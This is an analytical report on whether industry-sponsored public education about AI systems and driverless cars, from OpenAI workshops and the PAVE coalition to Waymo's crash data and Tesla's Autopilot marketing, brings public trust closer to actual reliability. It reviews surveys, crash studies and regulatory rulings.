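# Industry-funded public education and the calibration of trust in AI systems

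## What sponsored public education is and what calibrated trust means

In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began free workshops for 1,000 older adults in ten American cities. Its partner is a technology-teaching programme of AARP, the American association for older people. According to OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life*, participants learn to use ChatGPT "confidently and safely" for tasks such as understanding a confusing bill or spotting a scam.

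OpenAI also gains when more people use ChatGPT. Someone who leaves the workshop more confident may have had too little confidence before and about the right amount now, or may now have too much. The question is whether industry-funded teaching tends to bring the public's trust in AI systems closer to what the systems can reliably do or to push it above that.

Sponsored public education is teaching, demonstrations or information for the public, funded by firms that gain if people adopt the technology it covers. The practice is older than AI. Drug companies have long paid for education about illnesses and their treatments, and nuclear companies have run visitor centres and school programmes. A sponsored course can be perfectly accurate, since the definition depends on who pays for the course and not on whether its content is true.

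### Five kinds of sponsored education

- Classroom and workplace training. The American Federation of Teachers and three AI developers (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a $23 million academy that is to train 400,000 teachers, as Education Week (2026) reported.
- Exposure campaigns, which work by letting people try, ride in or see the system. A developer of self-driving cars might offer free rides to people who have never been in one.
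- Coalitions of firms and non-profits, such as Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, where vehicle and technology companies sit beside non-profit groups.
- Issue advertising, which promotes an industry or a policy instead of a product. The advocacy group Build American AI had about $50 million in hand for a campaign in favour of data centres, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).
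- Published safety information. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

One programme can be of several kinds. In November 2026 OpenAI held ChatGPT workshops for people who look after sick or elderly relatives, with the Alzheimer's Association and two other health charities as partners. The programme was both an exposure campaign and a coalition. It also included some ordinary instruction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026), participants learn, among other things, the limits of the tools and when to consult a health professional.

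Issue advertising fits the word "education" least well, although Build American AI lists "public education" among the things it will spend money on. The sponsors of issue advertising are also harder to identify. Build American AI, for example, does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced $500,000 of the group's money to Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the AI firm Perplexity, OpenAI's president and the founders of a venture capital firm.

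Workshops and advertisements also differ in what the sponsor wants people to trust. A workshop can change someone's view of how well ChatGPT explains a hospital letter. An advertisement about data centres can hardly do that, but if it works, it changes how people feel about the companies and how closely they think government should watch them. Whether those attitudes are justified depends on quite different facts from how well ChatGPT explains a letter, so "trust in AI" is too vague a phrase to test anything with.

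### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

Trust here means a person's expectation that a system will do a given task well, together with a willingness to depend on it. Reliance means using the system, following its advice, or leaving its work unchecked. Reliability is how often the system performs a stated task correctly or safely under stated conditions. Trustworthiness covers whatever qualities of the system and its maker would justify trust, including reliability, honesty and accountability.

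The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on factory and cockpit automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as only one of its causes. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt the machine but use it anyway because they have even graver doubts about doing the job by hand.

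Chatbots show the same gap on a large scale. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of American adults had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. So at least 30% of adults have used AI for research but do not trust it most of the time. They may check what it tells them, in which case they use it without relying on it very much. A survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG measured reliance more directly. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reported that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

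Distrust of a company is also different from distrust of its chatbot's answers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 20% have turned to them for medical advice. About six in ten lack confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The chatbot users and the doubters must overlap, since together they come to more than 100%. Someone can consistently think poorly of a company and follow its chatbot's answer about a rash. The low opinion is about the firm's honesty and accountability, while the decision to follow the answer depends on whether it is probably right, and perhaps on whether a doctor is available at that hour.

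Convenience may matter more than either. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking foolish, and instead used AI tools whose answers they doubted. One knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to use it in private, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." We can't tell from eight interviews how common this is, but where it does happen, a campaign could calibrate people's trust correctly without changing their behaviour.

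People's reliance on an AI system can also fail to match its reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 reasoning questions and then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for a wrong answer every time with others. Without feedback, participants came round to the always-wrong chatbot's answer 48% of the time and the always-right chatbot's answer 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive here, so the result does not mean people prefer bad advice. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came round to the always-wrong chatbot's answer 21% of the time and the always-right chatbot's answer 67% of the time.

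The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against. That limits how far the result applies to subjects people know well. But most people who ask a chatbot about a drug or a legal form are in the same position, except that they may never learn the correct answer.

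### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's reliability on each task. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces the idea to research on machine operators in the 1980s. Lee and See illustrate it with a graph that has the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. Above it is overtrust, where the person expects more than the system can deliver, and below it is what Lee and See call distrust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) prefers "undertrust" for the region below the diagonal, to stress the opportunities people miss. That term also suits this report better, because a person can trust a system a good deal and still trust it less than its capability warrants.

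Overtrust leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. With a chatbot, a user who overtrusts accepts an invented fact, while one who undertrusts misses out on good help. In medicine, rejecting a reliable system can itself cause harm, as Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) point out in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*.

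The Quinnipiac poll has a rare question that specifies the AI's reliability in advance. Pollsters asked people whose reading of a medical scan they would want if an AI tool were proven to be more accurate than a human. Fourteen percent would still rely on the human alone, which is undertrust given the question's premise. Another 81% wanted both, as a patient with perfectly calibrated trust could, because two imperfect readers may catch more problems than one would. One of the academics who commented on the poll took the 81% as a further sign of low trust in AI, but that conclusion seems hasty.

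Trust can fail to match reliability in two ways. The level gap is average trust minus average reliability across tasks. Tracking is how far trust rises and falls with reliability from one task or system to another. Suppose a chatbot explains official letters correctly 95 times in 100 and answers questions about drug interactions correctly 55 times in 100, and a user expects 75 out of 100 on both. The level gap is zero, but tracking is also zero, so the user will doubt good explanations of letters and believe bad answers about drugs. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also want trust to be specific to the function and the moment. Specificity in time matters a great deal for AI because companies replace their models every few months, and a lesson about what a chatbot gets wrong can soon be out of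 date.

Trust can also match reliability by luck. Suppose a pleasant advertisement raises someone's trust to 80 out of 100, and the system happens to be right 80 times in 100. The advertisement would have raised their trust just as much if the system had been right half the time, and their trust won't fall if the next version is worse. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives the stricter condition that automation researchers use, which is that the system's trustworthiness must *cause* the trust.

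### Why "did trust rise?" is the wrong test

Surveying people's trust in a system before and after a campaign shows whether their trust rose, but not whether it became more accurate. Suppose a system is right 80 times in 100, and one person expects it to be right 60 times while another expects 90. If the campaign raises both estimates by 10, the first person's estimate moves closer to the system's actual accuracy and the second person's moves further from it.

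The doubter now expects 70 and is closer to the truth. The enthusiast now expects 100 and has no reason left to check anything. Average trust has risen by 10 points, which a sponsor could report as a success, but the average error is still 15 points. A campaign that raises everyone's trust equally helps those who trusted too little and harms those who trusted too much. Whether the harm outweighs the help depends on how many people are in each group and what they use the system for, since trusting it too much on a drug dose can do much more harm than an afternoon wasted on a bad holiday plan.

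The same holds for one person across several tasks. If the user who expected 75 on letters and on drugs comes to expect 85 on both, the letters estimate improves, the drugs estimate gets worse, and tracking is still zero. To improve tracking, a teacher has to raise trust in some uses and lower it in others. A successful course might therefore leave average trust unchanged or reduce it.

The effect of public education depends on the system as well as the audience. As Haritz and colleagues note, communication about an unsafe system produces unjustified confidence, so the same workshop could do good with one product and harm with another. Surveying trust alone can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure the system's reliability.

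Making the material look informative does little to calibrate trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI advice more without improving their decisions, and others in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Lee and See's advice to designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", applies equally well to teachers.

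Researchers test for calibrated trust by checking whether people accept a system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 peer-reviewed studies of decision-making with AI that measured this objectively. Scoring calibration from these observations requires formulas and, above all, data on when the system was right.

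### Three positions

One view is that the public distrusts AI systems more than their record warrants, and that the firms that know them best can correct this by explaining them and letting people try them. A second view is that a firm that profits from adoption will present its system in the best light, so its teaching raises trust whether or not that trust is warranted. A third is that trust should rest on evidence from people with no stake in the outcome, such as independent testers, and that a sponsor's teaching cannot replace that evidence, however honest it is.

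The disagreement is partly about how much people trust AI to begin with. The 14% who would refuse a proven scan reader seem to need more encouragement. But participants in Jones and colleagues' study tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first and pulled back only after they saw it make mistakes. Initial trust can differ between people and tasks, and where it does, a single message for everyone will work poorly.

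Defenders and critics of exposure campaigns also disagree about what people learn from experience. Defenders expect people who ride in a self-driving car or use a chatbot to learn what it can and cannot do. Critics reply that a short, well-chosen demonstration will rarely include a failure. Formal instruction raises a similar dispute. OpenAI's course for caregivers covers the limits of the tools, but it is an open question whether hearing about those limits helps anyone recognise a wrong answer.

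Sponsors also have an interest in how the public sees AI. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) described an industry trying to focus public attention on AI's possibilities and away from its potential pitfalls. Such one-sidedness may do little damage if audiences know who is paying and discount the message accordingly, though they would also discount a true message. If they don't discount it, the case for independent evidence becomes much stronger, provided that such evidence exists and ordinary users see it.

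## The case that sponsored education corrects excessive distrust

Defenders of sponsored education attribute excessive distrust mostly to unfamiliarity. They argue that while this distrust lasts, people die in accidents that safer machines would have avoided. In their view, developers have to do the teaching because nobody else has the knowledge, the machines and a motive. Driverless cars are the best test of this argument because they have a long crash record to compare with public opinion.

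### Partners for Automated Vehicle Education

The coalition Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE) began in January 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The robot car industry just acknowledged it has an image problem* (2019), the idea came from a 2017 conversation between an Audi executive and a former head of the federal road-safety agency. They agreed that the public was confused, with some people fearing the technology and others too enthusiastic about what it could already do.

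PAVE's 20 founding members included carmakers such as General Motors and Toyota and the driverless-car developers Waymo, Cruise, Aurora and Zoox. They also included the National Federation of the Blind, the National Council on Aging and the government of Miami-Dade County. Audi and the National Safety Council, a non-profit group, co-chaired the coalition. PAVE did not disclose its budget or each member's contribution in its launch statement, so it is hard to judge how much the coalition depends on the companies' money.

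PAVE's launch plans included events where people could "see, touch and feel" the vehicles, workshops for policymakers with universities such as Stanford, and teaching materials for car dealers' staff. PAVE says its only goal is to inform the public and policymakers of the facts. Kelly Nantel of the National Safety Council told the Los Angeles Times that PAVE "is not a lobbying group at all" and would take no position on legislation. But its launch statement listed "a belief in the potential of automated vehicles" among the things its members share, so it isn't neutral about the technology.

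People can hold that belief for reasons other than profit. The president of the National Federation of the Blind had pressed carmakers for years to make driverless cars usable by blind people, and PAVE gave him a role in its work. Unwarranted public distrust could make his members wait years longer for a car they can use alone.

### Does the distrust come from unfamiliarity?

In February and March 2020 the polling firm SurveyUSA surveyed 1,200 American adults for PAVE. Forty-eight percent said they would never get into a driverless taxi, and nearly three in four thought the technology was "not ready for primetime". But 60% said they would trust driverless cars more if they better understood how the technology worked, and 23% said they would not. Fifty-eight percent said a ride would increase their trust, and 24% said it would not. PAVE's director concluded that "education and outreach are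 the keys to improving trust".

The poll doesn't establish that. The 60% and the 58% are people's predictions about themselves, and people readily agree that they would trust something more if they understood it better. Most of them probably imagine a reassuring explanation. Someone who learned how a car's sensors can fail would also understand the car better, but might trust it less. A study that measured trust before and after real rides would be much better evidence of cause.

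Other remedies did nearly as well in the same poll. Fifty-four percent said they would trust driverless cars more if the cars needed government approval, as human drivers need a licence, and 51% said the same if the cars carried cargo before people. If these forecasts are a reason to fund education, they are also a reason to license the cars. The AASHTO Journal's *PAVE Survey* reported that Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee responsible for the issue, had told a hearing that February that public acceptance of driverless cars "depends on their reliability and safety".

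PAVE's better evidence is that 58% of respondents who owned cars that help with parking thought the advantages of driverless cars outweighed the disadvantages, compared with 34% of everyone polled. This fits the idea that familiarity increases trust, although people who like new technology are also more likely to buy it.

The same comparison also suggests that familiarity with one kind of automation can produce false beliefs about another. No completely driverless car was on sale in 2020, but 19% of respondents thought one was, as did 59% of owners of cars with remote parking systems. These owners also rated their own knowledge of driverless cars among the highest in the poll. PAVE deserves credit for publishing this.

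### Waymo's crash record

When PAVE ran its poll, there was hardly any safety record for the public to know about. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars covered only about 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020. An average human driver would probably cover that distance without a police-reported crash, so the three in four people who called the technology unready were arguably right.

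By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas with those of ordinary drivers there, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about a third of them go unreported. On this comparison, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

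Waymo did this analysis itself, but its staff published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, so outsiders can download them and repeat the calculations. Waymo is less careful in its publicity. In a September 2026 post, it called the data "unequivocal" and announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The 841 is an estimate of crashes avoided, calculated by subtracting the number that happened from the number expected at the human rate. Waymo assumes in a footnote that each would have injured at least one person.

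The best outside check comes from Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They examined reports of 736 self-driving car crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost exactly the reduction Waymo itself found using a different method.

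The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and their own judgement about which crashes counted. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated.

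In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said, "On a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers." The comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat the human average and still drive worse than a careful person.

It is still unknown whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 63 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that these figures count different things. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so the average vehicle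 is in one about every 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo's cars. In one of Waymo's two crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light.

The reply's arithmetic is right, but neither side thinks two crashes can settle anything. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison of deaths would need about 2 billion miles. Zipper also quoted Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, as having seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the cars' safety. The IIHS study, published six months later, addresses much of that complaint.

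The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. A report from Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing fleet and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026) rejects the finding about serious injuries and deaths. Waymo says no public figures are good enough to compare it with professional drivers across a wide range of crashes.

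### Public comfort in 2026

Public comfort remains low relative to this record. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, 24.7% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car (Batur and Pendyala, *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*). About 7% had ridden in one, and roughly three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong.

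Some of this is probably undertrust, at least of Waymo. But the survey asked about "an autonomous vehicle", not Waymo, and most respondents had no particular company's car to judge from. Comfort also isn't an estimate of risk, since a person can believe that flying is very safe and still be uncomfortable on every flight. And the scale had a neutral midpoint, so not all of the other 75% said they would be uncomfortable.

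To find undertrust directly, researchers would have to survey people on how often they think Waymo cars crash compared with ordinary drivers, then check the answers against crash records. Asking the same people about Tesla and Zoox would also show whether they distinguish between companies.

### The cost of waiting

Defenders of driverless cars also argue that people are killed or injured every year that hesitation continues. The Argument warns that "a lot of people are going to die if we indulge uncertainty" that the data don't support. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo, the study found that earlier release could prevent more harm.

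About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of all driving and killed 10% fewer people per mile than human drivers. They would save 400 lives a year. If the country instead waited ten years for cars that killed 90% fewer, it would save 3,600 lives a year after that, but it would lose the 4,000 people the earlier cars would have saved. Waiting saves no extra lives if the better cars would arrive on the same date anyway, and it is even worse if experience with the early cars would bring the better ones sooner.

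The conclusion depends on that "as long as". In the example, anger about early crashes would cancel the 4,000 lives saved if it kept driverless cars off the road for a little over a year after the better ones were ready. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise car in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and end driverless programmes. Teaching people to expect too much would probably make the next backlash worse, so even someone who cares only about fast deployment has a reason to want calibrated trust.

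Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, also presents a moral objection alongside the statistical argument. A drug company can't avoid the rules on trials by pointing out that cancer patients would die anyway. The comparison has some force against releasing an untested car, but much less against one with Waymo's record, which is closer to a drug that has already done well in large trials.

Even if early release saves lives, that supports public education only if distrust is holding the cars back. Distrust did seem to matter in 2018, when a Senate bill to allow hundreds of thousands of driverless cars stalled partly over safety concerns. But by the middle of 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities, according to the trade association NetChoice, while only a quarter of Americans felt comfortable riding alone. A taxi company can grow quickly by serving a willing minority.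 Educating the rest may still save lives, but probably fewer than the argument for early release suggests.

### What one company's record can support

NetChoice also writes that the results for driverless cars in general are public and "anyone can check them". That is true of Waymo, but other companies must report their crashes and not their miles, so nobody can work out their crash rates. The IIHS researchers counted 50 crashes by Cruise cars that a person would probably have reported to the police, but could not say whether that was many or few for the distance driven.

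Self-driving systems can differ greatly in safety. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, a free software system, in simulation and on a test track. Like Waymo's system, Autoware is classed as Level 4, meaning it is supposed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This result doesn't show how Tesla's or Zoox's taxis perform, but it does show that the label "driverless" doesn't guarantee safety.

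PAVE teaches the public about automated vehicles as a class, and both Waymo and Cruise were founding members. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle hit her. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the incident, and General Motors later closed Cruise. A San Francisco resident who had learned from a demonstration that driverless cars are safe would have had no reason to trust one company's taxis more than the other's.

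The claim that only developers can teach the public is partly right. Developers own the cars, so nobody else can offer the rides. They also control much of the evidence, but largely because no national rule requires them to publish their mileage. When Waymo chose to publish its mileage, outside researchers could check its safety claims and explain them to the public without being its partners.

### How PAVE judges its success, and its reply to critics

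PAVE planned to use the 2020 poll as a baseline and judge its campaign partly by changes in public sentiment, according to Transport Topics' *Americans Still Skeptical of Self-Driving Cars, Poll Shows*. Its director, Tara Andringa, said that companies were investing heavily while polls showed distrust, and that "the point of PAVE is to help bridge that gap". If sentiment is the measure, any rise in trust counts as success, whether or not it was warranted. A better measure was the share of respondents who knew that they could not own a completely driverless car, which was only 55% in the poll. Raising that share would have corrected a false belief, whatever happened to average trust.

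Critics doubted from the start that such a coalition could be objective. The head of the Consumer Federation of America compared it to tobacco companies promising a safer way to deliver nicotine. Nantel answered that "the power of the group is its diversity", since its members include safety and disability groups as well as manufacturers.

PAVE's more convincing reply is that it also tries to reduce trust where trust is too high. Nantel criticised the name of Tesla's Autopilot, a system that needs a driver's constant attention, for implying that the car drives itself. Andringa told Transport Topics that some companies' advertising leads people to believe cars "are capable of more than they are". Tesla was not a founding member, so the coalition had little to lose by criticising it. But General Motors also sells driver assistance, and a public that understood the limits of such systems might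 pay less for them. Telling people to trust one member's taxis less than another's would be a harder test of PAVE's neutrality.

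## The case that sponsored education inflates trust

Critics of sponsored education can argue that a company is able to push trust above what its system warrants even when everything it teaches is true, because the company picks the facts, the partners and the place for the demonstration. This is a better argument than accusing sponsors of lying. Critics usually cite drug companies' teaching about opioids as a warning. The consumer group Public Citizen has criticised AI companies' own programmes, but the best-documented cases involve cars.

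### Sponsors of literacy

Some of the critics' vocabulary comes from research on reading and writing. In the 1990s Deborah Brandt, a professor of English, interviewed more than 100 Americans about how they had learned to read and write. In *Sponsors of Literacy* (1998), she used "sponsors" for the people and institutions that kept appearing in their memories. Sponsors "enable, support, teach, model, as well as recruit, regulate, suppress, or withhold literacy", and they gain something by it.

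A sponsor and a learner can want different things. Brandt gives the example of a children's baseball team that wears an insurance agency's logo on its shirts. The children want to play and don't care about the agency's image. Learners can also use the lessons for their own ends. English Sunday schools taught working-class families to read as a religious duty, but the families demanded writing and arithmetic too, because those improved their prospects. Still, Brandt thinks the sponsor's interests usually shape literacy.

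In March 2026, companies including Google, Apple, Intel and Oracle signed a White House pledge to invest in AI education for young people. The Modern Language Association, which represents teachers of languages and literature, applies Brandt's idea to the signatories in *AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power*. It argues that these companies have become literacy sponsors, who decide who gets taught and what the learning is for, and that turning a generation into consumers of AI products does not empower it.

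Brandt's definition of a literacy sponsor also covers priests and older relatives, so calling a company one is not by itself an accusation. The label gives critics a reason to ask what the company gains and what it leaves out of the lesson, but it doesn't show whether pupils end up trusting AI too much. MLA itself cites a study in which people who knew less about AI were more inclined to see it as powerful and magical. If knowledge does reduce that awe, even a self-interested course might lower some pupils' trust.

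### How accurate teaching can mislead

The simplest way to inflate trust is to choose which true figure people see. In July 2023 Cruise ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". InsideEVs' *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* reports that the company told readers its cars had 92% fewer collisions in which they were the primary contributor. That was the largest of three reductions in Cruise's own summary of its first million driverless miles, which also gave 54% for all collisions and 73% for collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. The 73% figure would have been more useful to anyone deciding whether to ride in one, because a crash hurts a passenger just as badly when somebody else caused it.

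Demonstrations allow the same kind of selection, because the sponsor chooses the road. The motoring association AAA tested four cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a driver who keeps watching. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports that the systems did best on motorways and struggled with curves, faded lane markings and busy junctions. On a test track, all four coped easily with a tow truck ahead of them. But when a car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle, three of the four needed the driver to step in to avoid a crash. Someone who rode along only for the tow truck test would have seen an honest demonstration with no failures.

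A sponsor could easily include the stationary vehicle in the demonstration, which would then teach people something about the system's limits. AAA evidently thinks demonstrations can help, because it advises drivers to ask a dealer for one. Dealers occasionally demonstrate a failure accidentally. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) cites a Texas lawsuit over a sales demonstration in which the automatic brakes didn't stop the car after the salesperson allegedly told the driver to let them.

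Sponsors can also borrow credibility from their partners. Cruise partnered with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and in a MADD announcement a Cruise director said that cars which don't drink, get drowsy or text "can and will save lives". But a car can avoid those faults and still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware, which has none of them, crashed far more often than human drivers do. MADD's reputation comes from its work on drunk driving, which doesn't qualify it to judge how well Cruise's cars drive. Teachers might similarly take their union's part in the AI training academy as an endorsement of the partner companies' chatbots.

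The partners can reply that MADD has its own reasons to want cars that can take drunk people home, and that a union can insist on lessons about a chatbot's mistakes. Whether a partner restrains the sponsor or only lends its name to the campaign probably depends on who writes the material.

Another complaint is that companies teach people to use a product and call it literacy. OpenAI's workshops for older adults teach ChatGPT. A participant might leave able to get a good summary of a hospital bill without knowing how often the summaries are wrong, or whether a rival's chatbot makes fewer mistakes. Product training can still be useful, since people have to practise on something. MLA suggests that students experiment with a Google tool, Gemini Gems, and use the experience to criticise the idea that AI is magic. The Sunday-school families similarly took more from their lessons than the church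 had intended.

Finally, education can direct attention to what users don't know and away from what the maker did. MLA calls this a remediation narrative, in which teaching is meant to fix people who have fallen behind. Carmakers have a version of this narrative. Robertson quotes a journalist's observation that carmakers typically blame "driver error" when a driver-assistance system fails.

Between 2011 and 2013, Google developed a system for motorway driving and let employees commute with it while cameras recorded them. One worked on a laptop, another put on make-up, and a third slept for 27 minutes at 60 miles an hour. Google abandoned the product rather than offer a training course, and concentrated on the driverless cars that became Waymo.

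### Autonowashing

The researcher Liza Dixon coined the word "autonowashing" in 2020 for the practice of making a vehicle's automation sound more capable than it is. She modelled it on "greenwashing", where companies exaggerate their environmental virtues. Robertson lists Dixon's five signs of it:

- vague language that users are likely to misunderstand
- deceptive claims, including claims of autonomy that no third party has verified
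- influential people who misuse the system in public
- idealised media coverage in which the system needs little or no supervision
- attention to the automated features at the expense of the need to supervise them

An advertiser can show several of these signs without making a false statement. Dixon judged that Tesla showed all five, but it wasn't alone. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz advertised a car by asking whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself". It withdrew the campaign after complaints, according to The Next Web's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020).

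Defenders of sponsored education reply that all this is advertising, which they dislike too, and there is some evidence that they do. PAVE's staff had already criticised the name Autopilot, and in November 2020 the coalition invited Dixon to explain why autonowashing is, in the words of PAVE's *Autonowashing* (2020), "so important to resist". Dixon does not oppose driver education either. She told The Next Web that manufacturers should adopt clear, common language and monitor drivers properly, and the article presents driver education as perhaps the most effective remedy.

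### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Advertising and education are hard to tell apart on a carmaker's website, where buyers go to learn what the car does. Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016. In a 2016 video it told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". From May 2021 its marketing described a system that could make short and long journeys "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) notes that cars with these features could not drive themselves then and still can't.

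Tesla also disclosed that Full Self-Driving could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or bad weather, among other things, according to Auto Dealer Today. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, considered that disclaimer inadequate and brought a case against Tesla's licences.

An administrative judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving misleading. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name Full Self-Driving literally. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the decision, though its own commentary is strongly critical of Tesla. The judge called Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge did not find Autopilot plainly false, but placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead.

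The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word Autopilot before a dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using the term Autopilot in its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

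Tesla complied with the ruling but also sued to overturn it, arguing that the DMV had never proved that customers were confused. Tesla's best evidence is puls Marktforschung's *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), a Tesla-commissioned survey of 675 German owners. Ninety-eight percent said they understood that they had to keep control of the car, and 7% said the name Autopilot had made them think it was fully autonomous.

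But the interviewers asked about the name only after a series of questions reminding owners of Tesla's warnings, and nearly all of these owners had used the system. Surveys of the wider public gave worse results. AAA found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car by themselves. In a 2019 IIHS survey of 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot. *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* (Young, 2019) reported that more people thought each risky behaviour was safe with Autopilot than with any of the four other system names. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reported that even Tesla's polling expert in the DMV case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused.

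Both sets of results can be right. The name could mislead people who know nothing else about the system, and the warnings could correct most of them once they own the car. That would favour manufacturers' instruction, at least as judged by people's stated beliefs. But people who know the rule may still break it. In December 2022 German police followed a Tesla for 15 minutes at about 110 kilometres an hour while its driver lay back with his eyes apparently closed.

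### Does liability keep companies honest?

Companies can lose a great deal when customers trust their products too much, and defenders of sponsored education say this gives companies a strong reason to teach the products' limits. Robertson partly agrees. Carmakers claim that the driver is fully responsible when a supervised driving system fails, but she thinks American courts will often make the companies share the cost, in part because their marketing encouraged the misplaced trust. In early 2026 a federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. Electrek reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and has settled at least four other crash cases since the verdict.

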